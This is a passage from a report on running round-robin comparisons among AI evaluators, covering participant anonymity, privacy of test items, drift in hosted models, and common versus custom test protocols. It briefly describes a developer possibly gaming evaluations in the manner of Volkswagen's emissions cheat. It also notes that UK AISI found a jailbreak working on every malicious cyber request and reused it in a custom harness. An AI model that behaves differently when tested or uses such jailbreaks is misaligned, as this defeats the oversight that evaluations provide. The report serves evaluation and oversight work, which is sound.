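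A university group with good statisticians is probably the best choice to run a mixed exercise, with a government institute handling any hazardous items and a third body, such as a law firm, holding the code key. If only governments take part, the Network could run the exercise through a member that agrees not to submit a result.

### Codes or names

The report on a proficiency test gives every participant's results under a code to keep names confidential, though a laboratory can waive confidentiality. Key comparisons publish participants' names, which appear in the report from the first confidential draft onwards.

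Metrology institutes take part in comparisons even though their results are published by name. At the end of 2025, BIPM counted 258 institutes in its mutual recognition arrangement and 2,010 registered comparisons. BIPM (2026) has since begun hosting the reports on its own website, which makes them easier to find. But the institutes benefit from taking part, because their results support more than 26,000 peer-reviewed declarations of what they can measure, which other countries recognise. An AI institute that published an unflattering deviation would get no such recognition, so the metrologists' willingness to be named is weak evidence about what AI evaluators would accept.

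Identifying participants by code instead of name probably makes them more candid. An evaluator whose name will not appear has less reason to hide that its answer parser broke or that it ran out of budget, and such details often explain a deviation. Named participants will check their work more carefully before submitting it, which improves the result but makes it less typical of their everyday work. These are inferences from other fields, because the Network named the participating institutes in all three of its joint exercises.

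Naming participants is better for public trust. A ministry that wants to hire an evaluator cannot use a table that lists participants as P1 to P8 to choose one, and anonymity lets an evaluator with a large deviation keep selling its services. But if the prospect of being named deters weaker organisations from taking part, a named table will make the field look more reliable than it is.

BIPM allows an institute that has never taken part in a comparison to join one in "pilot study" mode, which keeps its name out of the database and its result out of the reference value. The institute has to choose this mode before the measurements start, so it cannot base the choice on how well it did. The organiser of an AI exercise could offer small evaluators the same option while publishing the names of established ones.

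### Hiding the model instead

In the Network's agent exercise, Seah and colleagues named the participating members and identified the models only by letters, the reverse of a proficiency test. This mainly benefited the developers. Model B passed only about a quarter of its safety tasks, but the public could not link that result to a product. Hiding the models' names also kept attention on the test methods and helped the institutes, which depend on developers' goodwill, but it did not protect the institutes themselves, since they were named.

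Naming the evaluators and disguising the models is right for a round robin in principle, because the exercise is about the evaluators. The models were still fairly easy to identify, though. The report describes Model B as a smaller open-weights model that officially supports three of the tested languages (English, French and Hindi). It also gives scores for Models E and F on public benchmarks, which a determined reader could compare with published scores. If a developer supplies the shared model and takes part under its own name, replacing the model's name with a letter will do almost nothing to hide its identity.

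Hiding the model's name also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or checking whether a deviation comes from a known quirk of that model. The 2024 pilot named its model, and this does not seem to have harmed the exercise. A sensible rule would be to hide the name only until the developer has released a successor, when a poor score matters less commercially.

### Whether codes can work with three to ten participants

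ISO requires that readers not be able to identify participants "by inference", even when an organiser publishes results for academic purposes. An organiser can meet this requirement fairly easily in a chemistry scheme with eighty laboratories, but it is harder in an AI round robin, which is likely to have between three and ten participants.

With three participants, even summary statistics let each one work out the other two scores. Suppose the participants score 62, 66 and 73%, and the organiser publishes only the mean, 67.0, and the standard deviation, 5.6. The participant with 62% knows that the other two scores add up to 139, and only 66 and 73 have that sum and give the published standard deviation. The participant still has to guess which rival got which score, with a one-in-two chance of being right. With four participants, any two who pool their scores can make the same calculation.

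Arithmetic is less likely to reveal who produced a result in a larger group, but other clues still can. ISO expects participants who use their own methods to describe them, and the description may identify the participant. A result produced with Moonshot, for example, would point to Singapore, which used that software for the agent exercise. Results by language are even more revealing. Each institute in that exercise annotated its own languages, so a chart of results by language is nearly a chart of results by institute, and a Kiswahili score points to Kenya.

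The developer that hosts the model can see even more, because it knows which account sends each request, when, and with what prompt. The organiser could route all the requests through a single account, but the developer could still recognise an evaluator with a distinctive harness by its prompts. A common protocol makes this harder because every evaluator sends the same text.

Whether codes are worth using therefore depends on who they are meant to stop from identifying the participants. With eight to ten participants following a common protocol, codes should stop a casual reader from matching names to scores, but they will seldom stop a developer that hosts the model. With three participants, they are pointless. If the participants use their own methods, the organiser should not promise anonymity.

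Two precautions are easy to take. The organiser can refuse to publish results for any subgroup with fewer than three members, which rules out a separate line for "developers" if only two took part. It can also give each participant a different code in each table, so that a reader who recognises one result cannot use the code to find that participant's others. Changing the codes also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the same evaluator deviates on every test.

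### Keeping the test items private

An evaluator may be willing to publish its name but still want to keep its questions private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, analyse conflicts over private information between one model owner and one evaluator. Each side has a private set, the information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set, the information it needs from the other. A privacy problem exists if one side's private set overlaps with the other's required set, and the problem is mutual if this happens in both directions.

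The owner wants to protect the model's weights and training methods, though some of this information would help the evaluator interpret its results. The evaluator wants to protect its test items because the owner might train later models on them, deliberately or not, and because some contain dangerous information. The owner does not strictly need to see the items, but it may want to monitor whether the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, and doing so reveals the items.

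Bucknall and colleagues extend the argument to methods and metrics, using Volkswagen as an analogy. Volkswagen's cars used steering wheel position, speed and other signals to recognise the official emissions test, and ran their emission controls differently the rest of the time. A developer could game a test more easily than Volkswagen did, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

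Evaluators mostly reach closed models through the owner's API, where the owner could in principle record everything. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store requests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders can verify it. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark did not trust such arrangements enough to send their fully private puzzles through the API, so they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set.

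A round robin makes the problem worse because every participant needs the items. A developer that takes part receives them directly, so data retention hardly matters. Early leaks do little harm to the exercise itself, since the shared model has finished its training. They mainly harm later rounds, because newer models may have learned the answers.

The organiser can limit the exposure of test items by writing them for a single round and then retiring them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute, points out that developers can generate similar training material from released questions, so the organiser should publish only a small sample and keep the rest private even after retiring them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions, answers or both private. In a round robin, participants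 could receive the questions and send back transcripts for the organiser to mark. This protects the answers, but the exercise would no longer compare how participants score, which is one of the ways evaluators differ.

Bucknall and colleagues also propose a trusted intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. The organiser of a round robin is well placed to do this. The intermediary has to run the model itself, because the owner would see any questions forwarded to its API. Few developers will hand over the weights of a closed model for that purpose, and Bucknall and colleagues concede that the idea is politically difficult. They know of no cryptographic method that guarantees an API operator is not keeping logs, and an early demonstration with secure hardware had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator, so technical solutions are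 further off. A first exercise can avoid most of these difficulties by using a model with downloadable weights, because no developer has to be involved.

Sharing test methods with the developer may improve an evaluation. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but think that independence may justify having to rediscover what the developer already knows. A round robin can accommodate both views. Participants submit their results first, then the developer comments on their methods, and anyone who wishes can run the test again. Reporting the two sets of results separately would show how much the developer's comments helped.

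### What to publish

The organiser has four main options.

| Option | What the public learns | Main drawback | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names with deviations | How far each participant was from the reference value | May deter new or weak participants | Key comparison |
| Codes with voluntary naming | Every deviation, and some of the names | Silence looks like an admission | Proficiency test with at least eight participants |
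| Delayed naming | Coded deviations first, names after a fixed period | The names may come too late to be useful | Mixed first exercise |
| Spread only | How much the participants disagreed | Nobody outside learns who deviates | Collaborative study |

Publishing only the spread of results is enough for a collaborative study, which evaluates a method. It would be a poor choice for a proficiency test, because customers could not tell good evaluators from bad ones.

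Voluntary naming tends to expose even the participants who don't volunteer. Those with the smallest deviations will name themselves first. Readers then assume that the others did worse, which gives the next-best a reason to come forward too. If four out of five have done so, anyone who knows the list of participants can identify the fifth. Participants may also name themselves only for their best test. ISO requires organisers to have a policy on how participants use reports, and here the policy should be that anyone who reveals one of its deviations must reveal them all.

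Delayed naming looks like the best choice for a first mixed exercise. All participants agree at the start that their names will appear, say, three months after the coded report. This gives them time to find the cause of a deviation and rerun the test, and the organiser publishes both figures with the name. Because nobody has to volunteer to be named, readers don't have to guess why some participants stayed anonymous. The timetable has to be much shorter than in metrology, where the first draft of a key comparison report may take six months.

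Pressure to publish disagreements between evaluators is growing. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work within AI companies. The signatories ask every frontier company to take on several evaluation organisations, and to allow and encourage these organisations to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. They also ask companies to limit non-disclosure agreements and not to retaliate against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions.

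These demands would remove a serious obstacle, since an evaluator bound by a strict non-disclosure agreement could not publish a deviation. But the signatories do not propose that evaluators measure their disagreement on a common test, and the letter's conditions fall mainly on companies. Evaluators would find it harder to sign up to a round robin than to the letter, because they would have to accept publicity about their own errors. The signatories also signed in a personal capacity, so their organisations have not committed to anything.

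### Withdrawal, correction and reply

Participants should be free to leave before they submit a result, as long as the report gives the number who started and the number who finished. The rules on withdrawal need to be strict after submission, because otherwise the participants with the worst results will tend to drop out and the spread of results will look too small.

In a key comparison, the pilot institute first looks for results that seem anomalous. It then asks the institutes concerned to check for numerical errors, without telling them how large the anomaly is or whether the result is too high or too low. An evaluator that knew its score was six points low might stop looking for mistakes once it had found enough to account for the difference. An institute that is asked to check can still infer that its result looks anomalous. Under BIPM's *Guidelines for CCPR Key Comparison Report Preparation*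 (2019), which covers measurements of light, the pilot contacts every participant to verify its results, and that would be the better approach for AI evaluations.

If the institute finds no numerical error, its result stands. After the first draft goes to participants, BIPM allows corrections only for slips such as typing errors, and nobody can withdraw. An outlier stays in the report but no longer contributes to the reference value. The main exception is a fault in the object everyone measured. In an AI exercise, the equivalent would be a change to the shared model halfway through.

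Singapore's parsing and token-limit problems in the 2024 pilot could be classed as numerical errors or as faults in the method, so an AI protocol has to define which errors participants may correct. A simple rule would let participants correct a score they copied wrongly, but the original result would stand if the correction required new code or a new run. The organiser can print the corrected figure beside the original, as the Network did.

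A metrology institute that thinks its result is unrepresentative can ask for a follow-up comparison with the pilot institute or another participant, which counts as a new comparison. Arranging one should be easier with an AI model than with a fragile physical standard, as long as the supplier has agreed to keep the snapshot available. If the organiser amends a report to correct its own mistake, ISO requires the amended report to identify the one it replaces and explain the change. The organiser also has to keep the original data.

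Under BIPM's rules, the first draft of a key comparison report is not complete until all participants have agreed on it. In an AI exercise, this rule would let a company with a bad result delay publication indefinitely. The exercise needs a fixed period for replies instead, perhaps thirty days, after which the organiser publishes the report with any objections printed in full. BIPM can refer unresolved disputes to its governing committee, but AI evaluators have no equivalent, so the plan should name an arbitrator.

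The supplier of the model should have a right to reply to the findings but not to edit them. The AI Evaluator Forum letter offers a workable limit on redactions. Companies may request them for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety. The arbitrator should decide disputed cases, and the report should show where something has been left out.

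Results on dangerous capabilities need more care. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which may need to know exactly how a safeguard failed. Thurnherr thinks the UK and US institutes should share evaluation standards and software with the Network by default, decide case by case on results for models already in use, and normally keep results for unreleased models to themselves until release. A round robin among governments will therefore be much easier to arrange with a released model.

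An advantage of a round robin over an ordinary evaluation is that the organiser can publish its main findings, which are differences between scores, without publishing the scores themselves. For example, a report can state that five evaluators' scores on a test of knowledge about pathogens agreed to within three points without revealing whether the model got 20% or 90% right. The agreement has to forbid named participants from publishing their own scores elsewhere, because anyone could then subtract the published deviation and recover the reference value. The explanation of a large deviation may also be more sensitive than the number. If one evaluator obtained a far higher score because it found a better way to draw out dangerous knowledge, the organiser can publish the size of the gap but should describe the technique only to the developer and to trusted government bodies.

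## Keeping the shared model the same for everyone

Before blaming a laboratory for a deviation, the organiser of the flour comparison has to show that the packets are alike (a homogeneity check) and stay the same until the last laboratory has finished (a stability check). Under the protocol by Thompson and colleagues, the organiser measures at least ten packets twice each. The batch passes the homogeneity check if the variation between packets is below roughly 0.3 times the standard deviation used to judge the laboratories.

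For an AI model, homogeneity means that all participants access the same model, run in the same way. Stability means that nobody changes it before the exercise ends. The file of weights (the numbers that training produces) can be copied perfectly, but it is only one part of the running service whose answers participants measure. The service also includes the hardware and software that run the weights, a chat template that turns a conversation into the text format the model was trained on, and often a hidden system prompt and filters. Any of these can differ between participants or change during the exercise.

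### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how much answers vary at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an openly released Qwen model and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

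The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which it rounds to 1,240.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic changes the last digits of the model's probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind another program for running models, also names varying batch size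 as the largest cause of these differences.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new software, and 42 after some improvements. The method guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software versions.

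An organiser that hosts the shared model could use deterministic software, but probably shouldn't for the main test. Repeat runs at temperature zero would be identical, so repeatability would look perfect even though a trivial change to a prompt might still change the answer. Deterministic software is more useful for checking that the model has stayed the same, because if a fixed prompt always gives the same answer, a different answer proves that something has changed.

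Random variation of this kind, together with the deliberate randomness at higher temperatures, can move a score by several points. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, tested one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model's average scores ranged from 74 to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but scores from repeat runs with a single set-up varied about as much.

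### How much hosts differ

Enough runs will average out random variation, but not a difference between hosts. In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a host offers a model) with the weights that Meta had released for four Llama models. The distribution of answers was statistically different at 11 of the endpoints. A host may cause this by storing the weights at lower precision to save money, adding a watermark or fine-tuning the model.

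Resellers may also serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" APIs, which sell access under the names of well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the models that one of these APIs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. Participants in a round robin should therefore use only hosts that the organiser has approved.

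Honest hosts choose different default temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, so a statistical difference does not prove that a host has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. Unusual settings make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the test removes this common shift. It then counts the individual answers that still stand out, since a substitute model produces such outliers.

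In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, the test had at least a 69% chance, with 200 requests, of catching a host that sent a tenth of its traffic to another model. Two older tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, never caught a host doing this once they had to tolerate the same legitimate variation. But the new test failed completely in one of the 16 combinations, and it can't check a closed model because it needs the weights.

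For a round robin, the effect on scores matters more than the effect on wording. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with everything else held constant, and every model's score varied. It considers the host the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. Some hosts cut answers off before the token limit they advertised. Others returned empty answers or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from the gateway that forwarded the requests, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do, so unreliable service caused part of the difference in scores.

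#### Moonshot AI's test for hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received so many complaints about its models as hosted by other companies that it published a test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search function, in the same cases as on Moonshot's own API. It reports the agreement as an F1 score, which would be 100% if the host and Moonshot's API always matched.

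Moonshot AI first repeated the test on its own API. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the API's agreement with its own earlier answers averaged only 76% and was 75.81% in the worst run, so the company set the pass mark for other hosts at 73%. In November 2025, two hosts missed it, scoring 72.2% and 68.1%. For an earlier Kimi model, the pass mark was 80% and the worst host scored 50.6%. Moonshot AI competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in their doing badly, but it published the code and half of the test requests so that others can check the results.

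The same weights can produce very different results on different systems. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the published weights of Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The largest fault was that vLLM dropped a chat template setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

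After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Some of the remaining errors were calls to unavailable tools. Moonshot's API has a component that blocks such calls, but vLLM did not have one. A participant that downloads the weights and one that uses the developer's API may therefore be testing different systems, even if neither has made a mistake.

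### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Different versions of a model can also share a name. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, o3 scored "a shade over 25%" on FrontierMath (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025).

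| | OpenAI's result | Epoch AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Pre-release version of o3 | Released version of o3 |
| Problem set | 180 problems, November 2024 version | 290 problems, February 2025 version |
| Computing per problem | Possibly much more | What the public version allowed |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the harness, the computing and the problem set as possible reasons for the gap. The models certainly differed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, that the released o3 was not the preview model ARC Prize had tested in December, and that users could not get as much computing as the preview had used. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the preview solved 76% of one set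 of puzzles with limited computing and 88% with more, while the released version solved 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Part of that drop may come from training, since OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's dataset but did not train the released model on it directly.

The change of problem set is unlikely to explain the whole FrontierMath gap. The released o3 scored 10% on the newer set of 290 problems, which is 29 correct answers. Even if the newer set included all 180 older problems and all 29 correct answers were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the older set, about nine points below OpenAI's figure. Differences in computing probably explain much of the rest, because OpenAI's announcement also included a second o3 score of 10% or less.

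Nobody outside OpenAI can say more precisely how much each change contributed to the gap, because everything changed at once. In a round robin, both organisations would have run the released model on the same problems with the same computing budget. OpenAI could then have added a run with more computing, and the difference between its two runs would have shown the effect of the increase. A third evaluator could have helped, but Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned and Epoch AI cannot share them without OpenAI's written permission.

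The test has also kept changing. Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An organiser therefore has to freeze the test items as well as the model.

### Four ways to provide the model

| Option | What can still differ | Works for the strongest closed models? |
|---|---|---|
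| Each participant runs downloaded weights | Precision, hardware, inference software, chat template, default settings | No |
| The organiser hosts the weights once | Server load | Only if the developer hands over the weights |
| Everyone uses a pinned API snapshot | Server load, hidden updates, filters, system prompt, treatment of accounts | Yes |
| The developer provides an endpoint with safeguards off | The same as for a snapshot, plus who has permission to use it | Yes, if the developer agrees |

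Downloaded weights are the easiest option to identify but the hardest to run consistently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are particularly at risk of testing it in a degraded state. Large models are also expensive to run. Moonshot AI has since published a broader test for hosts, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, and a full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Sharing weights makes sense mainly when the exercise is meant to test whether participants can run a model correctly.

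If the organiser hosts a single copy of the weights for everyone, all participants use the same template, software and precision, and only the server load still varies. As with the faulty InterCode tasks, a fault in the organiser's installation would affect everyone's scores without causing differences between them, so the organiser should compare its installation with the developer's own API before the exercise starts. This is the best arrangement for a first round robin, although it excludes most of the strongest models.

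With a closed model, participants normally have to rely on a pinned snapshot and trust the developer not to change it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a cheap way to check for changes. They sent a single letter, "x", to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests a change to the model, the software or the hardware, though the method can't show which.

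For six of the ten hosting companies, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at those rates, an endpoint has a 9 to 22% chance of changing during a six-week exercise. Many of these endpoints serve open models, so the rates for closed snapshots may differ, but the risk is still large enough that the organiser should plan for it.

An endpoint with safeguards off is useful for testing dangerous capabilities, because otherwise a low score may only mean that a filter blocked the questions. Turning off an external filter does not remove the refusals the model learned in training. A developer can supply a version without those refusals, but that version is a different model, and its scores do not apply to the one the public uses. All participants need the same endpoint. If a government institute gets the unfiltered version and an independent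 evaluator gets the public one, the differences between their results will mostly reflect the filter.

### A procedure for detecting changes

The organiser can combine the homogeneity and stability checks by having everyone run the same small set of check items at the start and end of the exercise.

1. The organiser records exactly what it is distributing. For downloadable weights, it publishes a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) for every file, including the chat template and configuration. The Kimi K2 correction changed a configuration file, so a hash of the weights alone would have missed it. For an API, the organiser records the dated snapshot name, endpoint, region, system prompt and default settings.
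2. It tests whether the endpoint obeys its settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes such a check for Kimi models, which have fixed decoding settings. The check confirms that the host accepts the default values and rejects all others. The organiser should also check the token limit and whether reasoning effort makes a difference.
3. It chooses about 200 check items that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and runs them ten times to measure normal variation.
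4. Every participant runs the check items before the main test and again afterwards, with identical prompts, settings and scoring software.
5. The participants do the main test during the same period, so that a change does not affect only the late ones. The organiser runs the check items daily in order to date any change.

The organiser should set the limit for declaring drift from the measured variation. If the organiser's ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. With a limit of three standard deviations, the organiser investigates any participant whose score on the check items changes by more than 6.4 points between start and end.

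The average change over all participants is a much more sensitive test of whether the model has changed for everyone. With eight participants, its standard deviation is 2.1 ÷ √8, or 0.75 points, so the organiser declares drift if the average moves by more than 2.25 points. The starting scores also serve as the homogeneity check. A participant whose score is more than about five points from the average of the others probably has a problem with its access, and should fix it before starting the main test.

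*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the choice of test as a balance between false alarms, missed changes and cost. A limit of two standard deviations would catch smaller changes, but with eight participants it would give at least one false alarm in about 31% of exercises in which nothing had changed. A better solution is to run the check items more often. If each participant runs them three times at the start and three at the end, the limit for the average falls to 1.3 points. If the organiser judges participants with a standard deviation of five points, this is within the 1.5 points (0.3 × 5) allowed by the chemists' 0.3 rule.

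Where the API returns token probabilities, the organiser can add the single-letter test. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter gateway returned the probabilities. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no visible effect on scores. After an alarm, the organiser should therefore rerun the check items and use only their scores to decide whether to stop the exercise.

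The protocol also needs a rule for requests that fail. When ARC Prize ran o3 at high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives about 30%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. Participants should retry failed requests a fixed number of times and report how many still fail. If more than, say, 2% are missing, the organiser should postpone that participant's run until the service improves.

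#### If the snapshot disappears

Developers retire old snapshots, and a supplier may retire this one despite having agreed to keep it available. If that happens, or if the check items show drift, only results from before the last satisfactory check count. Nobody may continue with the successor, even if the two models share a name, as two versions of o3 did. If at least five participants have finished, which is Horwitz's minimum for a collaborative study, the organiser can report their results. Otherwise everyone starts again on a reserve model that the organiser chose in advance.

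### Circulating two similar models

An organiser who uses only one model cannot easily tell a participant that always scores too high from one that did so once by chance. W. J. Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, solved the same problem for laboratories in the 1950s. In his method, each laboratory measures two similar but not identical samples, once each, and the organiser plots one result against the other. Laboratories that are high on both samples or low on both have a systematic bias. Random errors scatter the points in all directions.

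In an AI round robin, the samples could be two snapshots from one model family, or an open model and a lightly fine-tuned copy of it. In an invented example, five participants run the same test on models A and B. The reference values are the medians of their scores, 64% for A and 59% for B.

| Participant | Score on A (%) | Score on B (%) | Deviation on A | Deviation on B | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
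| P1 | 62 | 58 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| P2 | 64 | 61 | 0 | +2 | +1.0 |
| P3 | 63 | 59 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| P4 | 70 | 66 | +6 | +7 | +6.5 |
| P5 | 69 | 57 | +5 | −2 | +1.5 |

If the organiser had circulated only model A, P4 and P5 would have looked almost equally biased, but their results on model B differ. P4's scores are six or seven points high on both models, so something in its methods probably raises them. P5's scores are high on model A and slightly low on model B, which suggests chance or a problem that affects only model A.

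Running two models once each costs about the same as running one model twice. It also avoids the problem that Horwitz raises with known duplicates, because participants do not know how far apart the two scores should be. The organiser can make this gap harder to guess by hosting both models under neutral labels. Duplicate runs measure repeatability more directly, so an organiser that can afford it should ask for two runs of each model.

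The two models have to be similar enough for a bias to affect both in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. With a pair this different, a participant's harness might help one model and not the other, and the bias would look like random error.

Once results on the two models show a bias, the check items help to find its source. All participants run these items with the same prompts and scoring. If P4 also scores high on them, the likely cause is its access to the models, such as a host with a higher token limit. If its check scores are normal, the organiser should look at P4's own prompts, tools and scoring.

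## A common protocol or each evaluator's own method

Once every participant has access to the same model, the organiser has to decide how much of the test to prescribe. Under a common protocol, all participants give the model the same items with the same prompts, tools and settings, and the results show whether they can carry out the same test. If each participant uses its own method, the results show how much a conclusion about the model depends on who tests it. Readers of evaluation reports mostly care about this, since they usually see one evaluator's figure and wonder whether another would have reached the same verdict. But results from different methods are hard to interpret without results from a common protocol, because a gap between two evaluators may come from a simple fault in how one of them ran its test.

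In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates scoring from generation. Scoring "should always be comparable", because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in how the answers were scored. How strictly to standardise the prompts and settings that generate the answers depends on the aim. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, an evaluator will learn little from a prompt that suits the model badly. The guidance mostly excludes agents, although how strictly to standardise matters most for them, because an agent's harness does far more than pass on a question.

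The Network bases its advice on protocols on three principles from AI 800-2, draft guidance that NIST released in January 2026: comparability, external validity (the test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model) and cost control. Comparability favors a common protocol, and so does cost control, because a small evaluator can run a harness that someone else has built and debugged. External validity favors letting each evaluator choose its own method, since people who rely on a model for serious work pick tools that suit the model.

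### The case for a common protocol

When the organiser prescribes everything, a deviation has few possible causes. If seven participants report scores of about 50% and the eighth reports 40%, the eighth probably has a problem with its access to the model or its installation, and comparing logs should reveal it. Two harnesses written by different teams, however, may differ in hundreds of details, any of which could explain a ten-point gap.

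A fixed method also keeps results comparable over time. In its tests of short hacking tasks, UK AISI caps agents at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but it can then calculate and compare their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

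Evaluators who choose their own harness may also be tempted to keep adjusting it until it suits the benchmark, which raises the score without revealing anything new about the model. Epoch AI therefore considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but thinks evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find out what the best models can do.

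### The case for each evaluator's own method

A common protocol can lead participants to agree closely on a score that is too low. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for an agent to attack) when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction. If every participant had used a common harness without compaction, they would have underestimated the model by about the same amount, and the small spread in their scores would have made the result look reliable.

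A protocol also can't include a technique that nobody has found yet. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that reused the jailbreak from turn to turn. A real attacker could also develop new techniques, so a round robin that forbids evaluators from doing so is a poor test of which ones would notice a dangerous weakness.

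In OpenAI's playbook, the choice depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. For a controlled comparison, the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses one harness, or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. For a claim about capability under strong elicitation, the evaluator uses the strongest credible set-up and, if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, reports the result as a lower bound. OpenAI is writing about comparing models, but the distinction also applies to comparing evaluators. Eight evaluators running a controlled comparison should get the same score, but if each tries to elicit the strongest performance, their scores may differ without any of them having made a mistake.

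### Codex as a floor

OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to use Codex, its own programming agent, as a "common floor". It wants them to run at least a baseline through Codex, since users are likely to rely on it, but they may then use whatever else they like. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a Codex set-up guide written for outside evaluators.

The request is reasonable as a protection against under-elicitation. If a model performs worse in an evaluator's own harness than in a free tool that any customer can install, the evaluator's score is too low to support a claim about what the model can do. Codex CLI is also open source, so evaluators can inspect it and record which version they used.

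But the request gives the developer a say in how others test its model. OpenAI can train its models to work well in Codex and can update Codex whenever it likes. A participant whose Codex baseline is higher than its own result will also feel pressure to report the baseline instead. If several participants do that, the organiser will be comparing results that were all produced with OpenAI's method.

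The choice of harness may matter less than either side fears. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in OpenCode, an independent open-source harness. GPT-5.5's average score over three attempts was only 0.005 higher in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in OpenCode. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness.

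In a round robin, the developer's harness is most useful as a check on the common protocol. The organiser can run the shared model on some practice items in both the developer's recommended harness and a neutral one. If the model does about as well in the neutral harness, the common protocol can use that harness. If the model does much worse, the organiser should find out what the neutral harness lacks, which may be a single feature such as compaction.

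### How much the method changes the result

#### Harness

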